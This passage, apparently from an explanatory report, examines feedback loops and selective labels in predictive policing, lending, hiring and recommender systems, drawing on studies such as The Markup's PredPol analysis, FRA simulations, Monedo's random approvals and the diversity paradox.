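This simulation tests the effect of biased data, since it contains no patrols that discover crime and the same reports arrive whatever the model predicts. It still matters for feedback because, in the urn model, reports from residents are what limit the feedback loop. If two areas had equal crime but reporting rates of 28% and 13%, an urn containing only reports would settle at an incorrect split, with 68% of patrols going to the first area and 32% to the second.

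It is also unsafe to guess which neighbourhoods report the smallest share of crimes to police. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

### The forecasts that police received

The Markup's analysis is unusual because it used predictions that PredPol had produced for its customers. Journalists at Gizmodo had found the predictions on an unsecured server. The final data set held 5.9 million predictions for 38 American jurisdictions between 2018 and early 2021.

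In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In at least 27, they had a larger share of low-income households. In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, these neighbourhoods also had more arrests per head.

The files also contain nearly 9,600 PredPol predictions of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company advises police not to include such offences, but that each department decides for itself.

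The racial pattern could reflect bias in the records from past policing, a feedback loop that added to that bias, or, as the company maintains, more crime reports from residents of the places concerned. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it could not separate these explanations. It also added up the predictions over the whole period, so its results do not show whether they became more concentrated over time.

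It is also unclear how often officers acted on the forecasts, which matters because a forecast that officers largely ignore can't create much of a feedback loop. Nearly every department refused to release data on visits to the predicted areas. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions, although these records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers had spent less than a minute at most locations.

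### The European simulations

Because field data cover so little of the cycle, researchers have mostly studied the loop in simulations. The FRA simulation began with two districts that had equal crime. It used about 200 crimes a month, a year of past records and weekly updates. In the main example, residents reported no crime, and the districts started with 20% and 80% of patrols.

When the simulated police allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 to 80, in line with the urn model. FRA then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method for sorting cases into categories. After about 40 weeks, the second district was receiving every patrol.

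Naive Bayes eventually sent all patrols to one district even when both districts began with equal patrols. Each district ended up with all the patrols in five of the ten runs. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400. FRA attributes this concentration of patrols to the method's tendency to overreact to small chance differences in its training data.

Equal reporting rates in the two districts made a runaway loop less likely. If one district reported more than twice as much crime as the other and actual crime was nearly equal, most patrols could go to the district with less crime.

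FRA also tested a version of PredPol's published model on a grid of 25 squares. Actual crime was the same everywhere, but five squares started with more crime on record. The simulation sent five times as many officers to the five squares with the highest forecasts. After a year, the forecasts for those squares had risen and the others had fallen. The forecasts also became exaggerated when the starting records were accurate, including in a run based on car thefts in 138 areas of Berlin.

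Unlike the Bogotá study, these simulations test feedback, because patrols affect which crimes enter the records. But FRA assumed that a police visit makes detecting a crime five times as likely, a much stronger effect than the 20% increase in Lum and Isaac's simulation. The 40-week figure therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast for any real city. FRA stresses that the simulated decisions were fully automatic, whereas police managers would normally question a plan that sent everyone to one district. Technical limits on extreme predictions also somewhat reduced the feedback.

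### Baltimore and the comparison with hot spots policing

A police department that stops using predictive software will usually still use past crime to decide where to send patrols. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Semsar, Waters and colleagues, therefore compares PredPol's published method with hot spots policing, which directs officers to places with many recorded crimes. The hot spots came from a smoothed map of crimes recorded over either the past month or at least a year.

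The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019 and used real crime records from Baltimore. There were eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a 40% chance that residents would report a crime or no reporting at all. Semsar and colleagues ran each setting 20 times. Every officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so k officers together detected it with probability

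1 − 0.5^k

One officer would find half of all crimes, and three would find 87.5%. The crimes that officers detected or residents reported then became data for the next day's patrols.

On average, PredPol did better than hot spots policing. Police detected the largest share of crime under PredPol in seven of the eight settings. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police per crime was smallest under PredPol in six settings, and the gap in their average share of officers was smallest in five. PredPol also spread police most evenly among individual neighbourhoods in six settings.

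The trends were less favourable. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each kind of inequality grew during the 300 days.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, a year or more of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, police per crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

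Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures. By the last day, the hot-spot method with the longer history was the most accurate in six settings. A likely reason is that PredPol gives recent crimes more weight, which speeds up the feedback loop much as forgetting does in the urn model, while older records in the longer-history method dilute the latest discoveries. PredPol's better averages may therefore partly reflect the length of the simulation.

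The racial gap did not grow steadily. In some settings, patrols first favoured neighbourhoods of one race and then shifted towards the other, so the gap narrowed but could then widen in the opposite direction. Semsar and colleagues suggest that changes in reported crime, such as seasonal ones, could make bias subside and return in this way. They did not run the simulation for longer than 300 days because changes in crime itself would have become harder to separate from feedback. The 300-day results already have this problem, since patrols influenced the records in all eight settings and there was no run without feedback for comparison.

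The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol used as data. A neighbourhood was over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, nearly all the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed were Black. When it used all crimes, most were white, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations.

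An important limitation of this result is that the study treats Baltimore's crime records as a complete account of crime. If past policing had inflated the records for Black neighbourhoods, heavy patrols there would look proportionate and patrols elsewhere would look excessive. The simulation, unlike the Bogotá study, also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and it leaves out deterrence, the larger effect in Jabri's data.

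### Place-based forecasting in 2026

Police use of standalone forecasting products has declined. According to R Street, an American think tank, PredPol changed its name to Geolitica, and another company, SoundThinking, later absorbed its clients. SoundThinking now offers forecasts as part of a wider set of police software. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that predict offending by profiling individuals, but not ordinary forecasts about places. The Dutch police were using a place-based system, CAS, nationwide when FRA published its report in 2022.

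Doubts about whether the software works have contributed to the decline. RAND found no meaningful fall in property crime in a controlled trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield found that almost none matched a reported crime. R Street also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasting and found only six randomised field tests that accounted for crime moving elsewhere.

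Combining forecasts with other software could make a loop harder to find, since outsiders may not know which records feed into which recommendations.

### What data would show a loop

To check for a feedback loop, a department would need to archive each forecast with the records used to produce it, log where patrol cars went, and note whether an officer discovered each incident or a resident reported it. It could then calculate each forecast with and without the officer-discovered incidents. If the two sets of forecasts increasingly differed, and officers followed the version that included their own discoveries, this would be direct evidence of feedback.

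Random variation in patrols would strengthen the evidence. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* recommends randomising patrols among long-lasting hot spots with similar forecasts to treat similar communities more equally. The same procedure could serve as an experiment if each place kept its assignment for months. If there were a reinforcing loop, the places with more patrols would accumulate more recorded incidents and then higher forecasts, without a rise in actual crime.

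Measuring actual crime is the hardest part, because patrols may also change how willing residents are to call the police. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, but cautions that an unusual pattern does not reveal how much crime is missing. Estimating the missing crime would take victim surveys, and Akpinar and colleagues point out that correcting forecasts for individual squares would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. The experiment would also have to be large. Jabri's estimate of the effect on traffic incidents was still uncertain with about 2.35 million observations, each covering one box on one shift.

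## Loans and jobs: learning only from the people accepted

Lenders and employers usually have no second source of information about the people they turn away, whereas police still hear about some crimes in neighbourhoods they never patrol because residents call.

### Outcomes on record for only some people

Data have selective labels when they include outcomes only for the cases that a decision rule accepted. In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that anyone testing a replacement for a decision system therefore has to use data collected under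 the old one.

A lender may not know the outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the American online lending platform LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications refused that year. About 16% of the borrowers defaulted. Had every application been accepted, the overall default rate could have been anywhere from about 2%, if all the refused applicants had repaid, to about 89%, if none had. The repayment records alone cannot narrow that range.

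LendingClub also recorded loan amounts differently for accepted and refused applicants. The credit department may have already reduced the amount listed for an issued loan, while a refused application shows the full sum requested. A model that compares the two amounts could treat this difference in bookkeeping as a difference between applicants.

### Why wrongful refusals last

If a lender approves someone who then defaults, the default enters the data and makes the next model less likely to approve applicants. Refusing someone who would have repaid adds nothing to the data.

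Suppose a lender needs 85% of borrowers to repay. People in a certain group repay 90% of the time, but the lender doesn't know this. It makes 20 loans to the group and will continue only if at least 17 borrowers repay. The chance that 16 or fewer do is

P(X ≤ 16) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k), summed from k = 0 to 16, ≈ 0.13

So about 13% of the time, the lender stops lending to a creditworthy group because of bad luck alone. With 16 repayments, the lender estimates a repayment rate of 80%, and retraining the model never changes that estimate because the lender makes no new loans to the group.

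A group that repays only 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing the same test, so the lender is more likely to make a mistake about this group than about the other. But this mistake costs the lender money only for a while, because it keeps lending to the group, and after another 500 loans its estimate will very probably be below 85%.

More frequent reviews make wrongful refusals more common, because any review can lead the lender to stop lending and later reviews can't reverse that. If the lender reviews the 90% group after every loan from the 20th onwards, the chance that it has stopped lending to them reaches about a third by the 50th loan.

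This loop is degenerate but not runaway, because lending stops while the estimate does not change. The same thing can happen to a cutoff score. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) models a lender that approves only applicants above a threshold, and finds that the threshold can end up too high, so the lender approves too few people from minority groups.

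Missing outcomes can also push a model's parameter to an extreme value. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every accepted case has a good outcome. A larger parameter fits those cases better, so training on them alone selects the largest value allowed.

### Three loops in one loan

Besides leaving outcomes missing, lending decisions can feed back into the data through the interest rate and the borrower's credit score. The interest-rate loop can hide a model's errors. Suppose certain borrowers would default 8% of the time at 10% interest and 14% at 25% interest, because the higher payments are harder to meet. If a model wrongly predicts a 14% default rate and the lender therefore charges 25%, then 14% of the borrowers default and the prediction looks accurate.

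The lender could expose the error only by charging some similar borrowers less and comparing the results. Ordinary loan records are a poor substitute because the people who paid high rates are mostly those the lender already considered risky.

The interest-rate loop can combine with missing outcomes. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a mainstream bank and a subprime bank, which charges more. Everyone applies to both, and only the bank that issues a loan sees whether the borrower repays. If the mainstream bank refuses a group, the group's members can borrow only from the subprime bank at the higher rate, and even a perfect repayment record there doesn't change the mainstream bank's estimate of how likely they are to repay. In practice, credit bureaus share some of this information between lenders, which weakens the trap.

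In the credit-score loop, the outcome of a loan changes the borrower's position the next time they apply, with any lender.

### When a loan changes the borrower's score

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how one round of lending changes a disadvantaged group's average credit score, and whether rules meant to make lending fair leave the group better off.

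In their model, a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). The bank's expected profit from a loan and the borrower's expected change in score are

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where u₊ and c₊ are the gains from repayment, and u₋ and c₋ are the (negative) effects of default. A refused applicant's score does not change. If π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the chance that the bank approves them, the group's average score changes by

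Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance above 80% to expect a profit. This threshold is higher, so a bank that simply maximises profit lends only to people whose scores will rise on average. It may lend too little, but it does not lower the group's average score.

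In a hypothetical group of applicants, 20% have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance, and 50% have a 50% chance. A loan changes their expected scores by +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points respectively. The bank approves the safest applicants first and moves on to riskier ones as it lends more.

| Share of the group approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.5 |
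| 50% | +12.75 |
| 56% | +10.5 |
| 84% | 0 |
| 90% | −2.25 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. Some extra lending helps the group. When the lending rate exceeds 56%, the group gains less than it would have from a bank that sought only to maximize profit, and above 84% its average score falls.

They compare two fairness rules, with the bank maximizing its profit under each. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates in the two groups, while equal opportunity requires this only among the people in each group who would repay.

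Suppose that in the other group, 90% of people have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 60% chance. Left alone, the bank would approve 90% of them. Under demographic parity, it must approve both groups at the same rate, and the most profitable rate depends on their relative sizes. If the disadvantaged group makes up less than a third of the population, the bank approves 90% of each group, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls. If it makes up between a third and 60%, the bank approves 50%, which is the best possible rate for the disadvantaged group. If it makes up more than 60%, the bank approves 20%, the same share of the disadvantaged group as it would approve without the rule.

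So demographic parity does most harm when the protected group is small and lending to it at the rate that suits the majority would mean lending to many people who are likely to default. Liu and colleagues prove this in general form, and show that equal opportunity can cause harm in the same way. Neither rule is always better than the other, and equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. This happens if people in that group who would repay already had a better chance of approval than such people in the other group.

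Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black people making up 18% of the population and white people 82%. When a default cost the bank four times the profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity had nearly the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the group's average, because the bank lent too cautiously for that to happen.

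Liu and colleagues used real scores but simulated the lending, and their results depend on the assumed changes of 75 and 150 points. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates scores from 1 to 10 that rise one step after repayment and fall one step after default. Under that assumption, a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, so a bank could lend much more widely before doing harm. Liu and colleagues' model also covers only one round. *FairSense* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose decisions lower the scores of the lower-scoring group over time, at a speed that depends on the approval threshold and the penalty for default.

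Missing outcomes also affect the case for fairness rules. If a bank keeps estimating a group's repayment rate at 80% when it is 90%, it lends the group too little, and a rule that forces it to lend more is less likely to make it lend too much. Liu and colleagues show that such underestimation widens the range of situations in which fairness rules help.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. In a simple version, the lender fits a model to its past borrowers, uses it to predict outcomes for the people it refused, adds those predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes, and fits the model again.

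The predictions contain no new information about the people refused, but refitting the model on them counts them as evidence. Suppose the lender that saw 16 repayments from 20 loans refuses the next 200 applicants from the group and fills in their outcomes at its estimated repayment rate, as 160 repayments and 40 defaults. Its estimate stays at 80%. If it then makes 20 more real loans to the group and 18 are repaid, its estimate rises only to 81% (194 out of 240). The real loans alone would have raised it to 85% (34 out of 40), and lending could have resumed.

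A cruder method, hard cutoff augmentation, labels each refused applicant good if their predicted risk is below a threshold and bad if it is above. If the threshold is the lender's own 85% requirement, all 200 applicants are recorded as defaults. The group's recorded repayment rate, which had been stuck at 80%, becomes a runaway estimate and drops to 7%.

Reject inference is more likely to work if past decisions depended only on information in the lender's data, because accepted and refused applicants with the same details are then comparable. They may not be comparable if staff overruled the model because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment over a debt. Even if decisions depended only on recorded information, a strict cutoff leaves no borrowers with low scores, so the lender has to extrapolate. Reweighting the accepted borrowers, like the correction for patrol frequency,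 cannot make up for having no data at all.

### A lender that approved people at random

Measuring the distortion requires lending to people whom the model would refuse. The online lender Monedo did this in Spain, and Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues analysed the results in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). Their data cover 59,593 applications for small loans, each described by 2,409 features. Monedo accepted 39,579 of them through its usual process, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

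Of the loans that Monedo accepted in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those it approved at random. A lender that judged all applicants by the accepted borrowers would therefore greatly underestimate their risk.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained models using different ways of handling the refused applicants and tested each one on the random sample. The table shows the average share of bad loans if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants that each model rated safest.

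| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 24.6% |
| Parcelling (assumed default rates for each score band) | 24.0% |
| Reweight accepted borrowers | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

Three of the four methods that filled in outcomes did worse on this measure than ignoring the refused applicants. The exception was bias-aware self-learning, the method Kozodoi and colleagues propose. It discards the refused applicants who differ most from past borrowers, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the cases it is most confident about, and a more powerful model trains on the result. The gain was 1.8 percentage points, which the researchers call modest.

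Correcting how models are evaluated mattered more than correcting how they are trained. A lender that tests a model only on accepted borrowers will overrate it. Kozodoi and colleagues instead repeatedly simulated whether refused applicants would default, using earlier risk scores as probabilities, and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimate that better evaluation could add up to 5.7 percentage points to the return on each dollar lent, and better training up to 2.1. Both estimates depend on assumed loan sizes and interest rates.

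They also simulated the feedback loop, which they could not observe in the Monedo data. In each of 500 rounds, a model approved some artificial applicants, learned their outcomes and retrained. The model slowly improved as data accumulated, so the loop did not run away, but the model's share of bad loans stayed about 6 percentage points above that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Bias-aware self-learning closed about a quarter of that gap. Throughout, tests on accepted borrowers suggested that about 1% of approved loans would be bad, when the true figure was about 21%.

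The simulated loop was fairly mild, probably because training on accepted borrowers made the model too optimistic. An overly optimistic lender approves some people who default, and it learns from their defaults. Mistakes last when the model is too pessimistic about people, because the lender stops approving them and so doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. An average over all applicants can hide such mistakes when they affect a small group.

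### Exploration and who pays for it

The direct remedy is exploration, which in lending means approving some applicants who look too risky. Monedo's random approvals are one form. Another is to favour applicants about whom the model is uncertain, by judging each group on the upper end of the plausible range for its repayment rate. For a group with an observed rate p̂ from n loans, an approximate upper limit is

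p̂ + 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

After 16 repayments from 20 loans, the upper limit on the group's repayment rate is about 97%. This is above the required 85%, so the lender continues. If the group's true rate is 90%, the lender will usually learn this from further loans. If the true rate is 80%, the upper limit falls below 85% after about 246 loans. By then the lender has had about 12 more defaults than its 85% requirement allows. It accepts these to avoid giving up too early on a group that meets the requirement.

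The lender bears part of the cost of approving applicants at random, and may pass some of it on to other customers through higher rates. Borrowers who default are also harmed. If Monedo's 1,967 random approvals had performed like its ordinary loans, about 530 fewer of them would have gone bad. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assume, a loan to anyone with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying lowers that person's credit score on average. The benefits go to the lender and to later applicants, most of whom are not the borrowers who defaulted.

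Limiting exploration to people just below the cutoff reduces the harm, but teaches the lender nothing about people further down. Smaller loans also reduce the harm, although someone who can repay a small loan may not be able to repay a large one. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* reports that, in its model, limited exploration makes decisions fairer and eventually raises the lender's profit.

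### Exploration in choosing whom to interview

Exploration is less risky in hiring than in lending, because an interview that leads nowhere takes some staff time and does the applicant little harm. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

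Li and colleagues trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview from January 2018 to April 2019. The standard model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for unusual applicants:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much each feature varies in the training data. The bonus is large for someone whose combination of features is rare in that data. After every 100 applicants, each model was retrained on the outcomes of the people it had chosen.

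| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of women | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The standard model selected far fewer of them for interviews than the recruiters did, and the exploring model selected far more. The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but both produced many more than the recruiters. When the exploring model had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, the Black and Hispanic share of those it selected fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. When the standard model had a quota matching the applicant pool, only about 10% of interviews led to hires.

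The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because the study also has selective labels. Nobody knows whether the applicants a model chose but recruiters rejected would have been hired. Li and colleagues inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed, which works only if recruiters were not acting on information missing from the data. To check this, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to get the job than those chosen by lenient recruiters, which suggests that recruiters had little useful information beyond what was in the data.

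Neither model visibly learned during the 16 months. The exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because of the bonus, and there is no sign that it learned anything the standard model had missed. The models could retrain only on applicants they had selected and recruiters had also interviewed, which slowed any learning. In separate simulations, Li and colleagues found that exploring models learned more effectively when the quality of applicants changed. The study gives good evidence that exploration need not ruin the quality of hires, but it doesn't show exploration breaking a feedback loop in a working company.

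### Evidence from live lending

No known study measures a runaway loop in live lending. The best recent evidence from a lender covers errors at one point in time, and those errors do not fit the simple account in which the model grows steadily harsher on minority borrowers.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans issued in 2019 by an American online platform that fully automated approval and pricing. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, and loans to men returned 8.3%. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt the model from the same features. Their version underestimated the default risk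 of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women.

These errors occurred among people who received loans, so missing outcomes cannot fully explain them. American law bars lenders from using race or gender in such models, and without those variables a model's predictions for a group can stay wrong no matter how many of the group's repayments are recorded. Adding the variables to the rebuilt model removed the errors. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised the rate for women by 1.5 points.

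The audit provides little evidence about feedback. It examined the pricing of issued loans, so it would not detect a group of good borrowers whom the platform had stopped approving. It does give a hint about the interest-rate loop, because women defaulted less often than men at any given interest rate. If high rates caused extra defaults among women, they did not cause enough to make the overestimate accurate.

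To measure a loop, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of applicants before each retraining and track the model's errors on it for each group. Monedo's experiment shows that a lender can collect such a sample. But Kozodoi and colleagues had only one sample, so they could not tell whether the errors were growing or shrinking.

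## How recommendations narrow what people see and what is recorded

A recommender system scores items such as songs, films or products for each user and shows the ones with the highest scores. It collects clicks only on the items it shows, just as a lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. Clicks raise an item's score, and a higher score means the item is shown more often. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives the usual account of the result, in which popular items become increasingly dominant and the rest stay obscure.

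Recommendations may also change people's interests, but this loop works even if tastes never change. It distorts the record of what people like.

### Two equally good songs

Suppose a music app has two songs, A and B, and one in ten people who see either song plays it. In the first week the app shows each song to 1,000 people. A gets 104 plays and B gets 96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than half of such weeks.

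From then on, the app shows everyone only the song with more plays. After another 10,000 people, A has about 1,104 plays and B still has 96, so A's share of recorded plays has risen from 52% to 92%. This loop is both runaway and degenerate, like that of the food inspector who goes by raw counts.

Most services show a list, which softens the effect. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate the pull of the nth position as n^(−0.8), so second place gets about 57% as much attention as first. If the app lists both songs with the leader on top, the next 10,000 people play A about 1,000 times and B about 574 times. A's share then climbs towards

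1 / (1 + 0.57) ≈ 64%

and stops there. The record now makes A look about 1.7 times as popular as B, and the whole difference comes from a lucky week and the placement that followed. Dividing each song's plays by the attention its position attracts would remove the error, though not if B had no showings at all.

### One extra video in the feed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, provide field evidence that a small change in exposure can have lasting effects. They studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the scores of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied to a random 10% of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m. It ended for each user once one clip had appeared, and a typical user's feed has about 400 videos a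 day.

In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of those eligible for the boost received a reminder clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The campaign backfired, as late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher than in the control group during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Recommendations also changed over those eight weeks, with the boosted group's feeds containing a 3.9% higher share of games than the control group's, a 2.5% higher share of anime, and a 2.4% lower share of videos about books.

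Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity-related videos, so it showed them few and collected too little data to correct the estimate until the boost supplied more. The effects outlasted the boost and were strongest in categories popular with fans of celebrity content, which fits this explanation. But users also became more likely to play what the feed offered in almost every category, so the recommender's choices may not explain the whole effect. The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If it came entirely through people who saw a clip because of the boost, one clip would have nearly doubled their late-night use.

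### Retraining in a simulated community

Chaney and colleagues built an early and influential simulation of the loop. It has 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrive each round. Each item has a fixed value, or utility, for each user, who can judge about 98% of it in advance. Each round, a user multiplies the visible value of each item they have not had before by its position weight, and picks the item with the highest result.

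The simulation compares four common kinds of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, one matches item attributes to a user's past choices (content filtering), and one relies on the choices of the user's friends (social filtering). The fourth, matrix factorisation, represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and multiplies them to predict choices. A random ranking and an ideal ranking by true value serve as benchmarks.

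To measure how alike two users are, Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

J(u, v) = |Dᵤ ∩ Dᵥ| / |Dᵤ ∪ Dᵥ|

If one person chose A, B and C and another chose B, C and D, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the index shows excess similarity only when it is higher than it would be under the ideal ranking.

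When the recommenders trained only once, similarity between users and their nearest neighbours rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained every round for 90 rounds, similarity kept rising without a matching gain in utility. Even randomly paired users became more alike than under the ideal ranking. This effect was largest with the popularity recommender and smallest with content filtering.

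Users who got less utility, relative to the ideal, tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to a neighbour's. This correlation doesn't prove that becoming more alike caused the loss. In the model, users know almost exactly what they like, but they pick an item in tenth place only if it looks more than six times as good as the one in first place. This suggests that the loss comes from users' best items being ranked too low to be picked, which is most likely to happen to people with unusual tastes.

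In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) trained a matrix factorisation model on 1,000 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. They assumed that users watched every film the model recommended and gave exactly the rating it predicted. After ten rounds, the average distance between films, based on descriptive tags, fell from 6.75 to 6.30. No change they tried to a single user's ratings restored the diversity. But this loop contains no human response, because the model retrains on its own predictions as if they were real ratings, much like a lender that fills in outcomes for the applicants it refused.

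### Three kinds of narrowing

People often conflate three quantities when they discuss "diversity". Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are, collective diversity is how widely everyone's combined choices spread across the catalogue, and similarity is how much different people's choices overlap. These can change independently, as an example with four listeners and four songs shows.

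| What the four people play | Songs per person | Different songs overall | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B / C / D | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| AB / AB / AB / AB | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AB / AB / CD / CD | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| ABCD / ABCD / ABCD / ABCD | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Recommendations could broaden what each person consumes while concentrating consumption overall, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of listeners who each play one song until a recommender moves them all to the same two. Each listener's choices become more varied, but the group as a whole plays two different songs instead of four.

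### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the paradox persists when recommenders are retrained repeatedly. They started from two real datasets. One contains Amazon purchase records volunteered by American customers, with 1,021 users and 1,448 items after filtering. The other, from the music service Last.fm, covers 366 users and 9,254 artists.

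Barlacchi and colleagues simulated users who shop or listen on the same days as the real users did and make the same number of choices. For each choice, a user follows the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and picks from its list of 20 items. Otherwise the user chooses independently from a set in which 40% of the items are generally popular, 40% are the user's own past favourites, and 20% are random and unfamiliar. The simulation runs for 24 monthly periods, called epochs, and the recommender retrains after each one. The researchers ran it with adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

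They compared eight recommenders. The simplest, ItemKNN, suggests items that often appear with a user's past choices in other people's histories. BPR is a form of matrix factorisation, and NeuMF adds a neural network. NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL treat the records as a network linking users to items. DeepFM and DCN-V2 also use details such as a customer's age or a product's category.

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, serves for both individual and collective diversity. If a user has chosen d different items, with wᵢ choices of item i and an average of w̄ per item, then

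G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄)

G is 0 when the user chose every item equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate, so a higher value means less diversity.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had clearly more diverse histories, with every recommender. On Amazon the differences were smaller, and with some recommenders diversity dipped slightly at moderate adoption rates. But when Barlacchi and colleagues tracked each run month by month, the diversity of individual users' histories fell in both data sets, with every recommender and at every adoption rate.

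Both findings can be true. For example, suppose the average Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.50 when nobody follows recommendations, and from 0.20 to 0.40 when everyone does. People's histories end up more diverse when everyone follows recommendations (0.40 against 0.50), but they become less diverse over time in both cases.

Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory, because comparing the same users with and without recommendations is the right way to isolate the effect of recommendations. The decline in diversity over time occurs even at an adoption rate of zero, so it doesn't depend on a recommender. The model of independent choice also contains a feedback loop, since 80% of the items it offers are already popular or familiar to the user.

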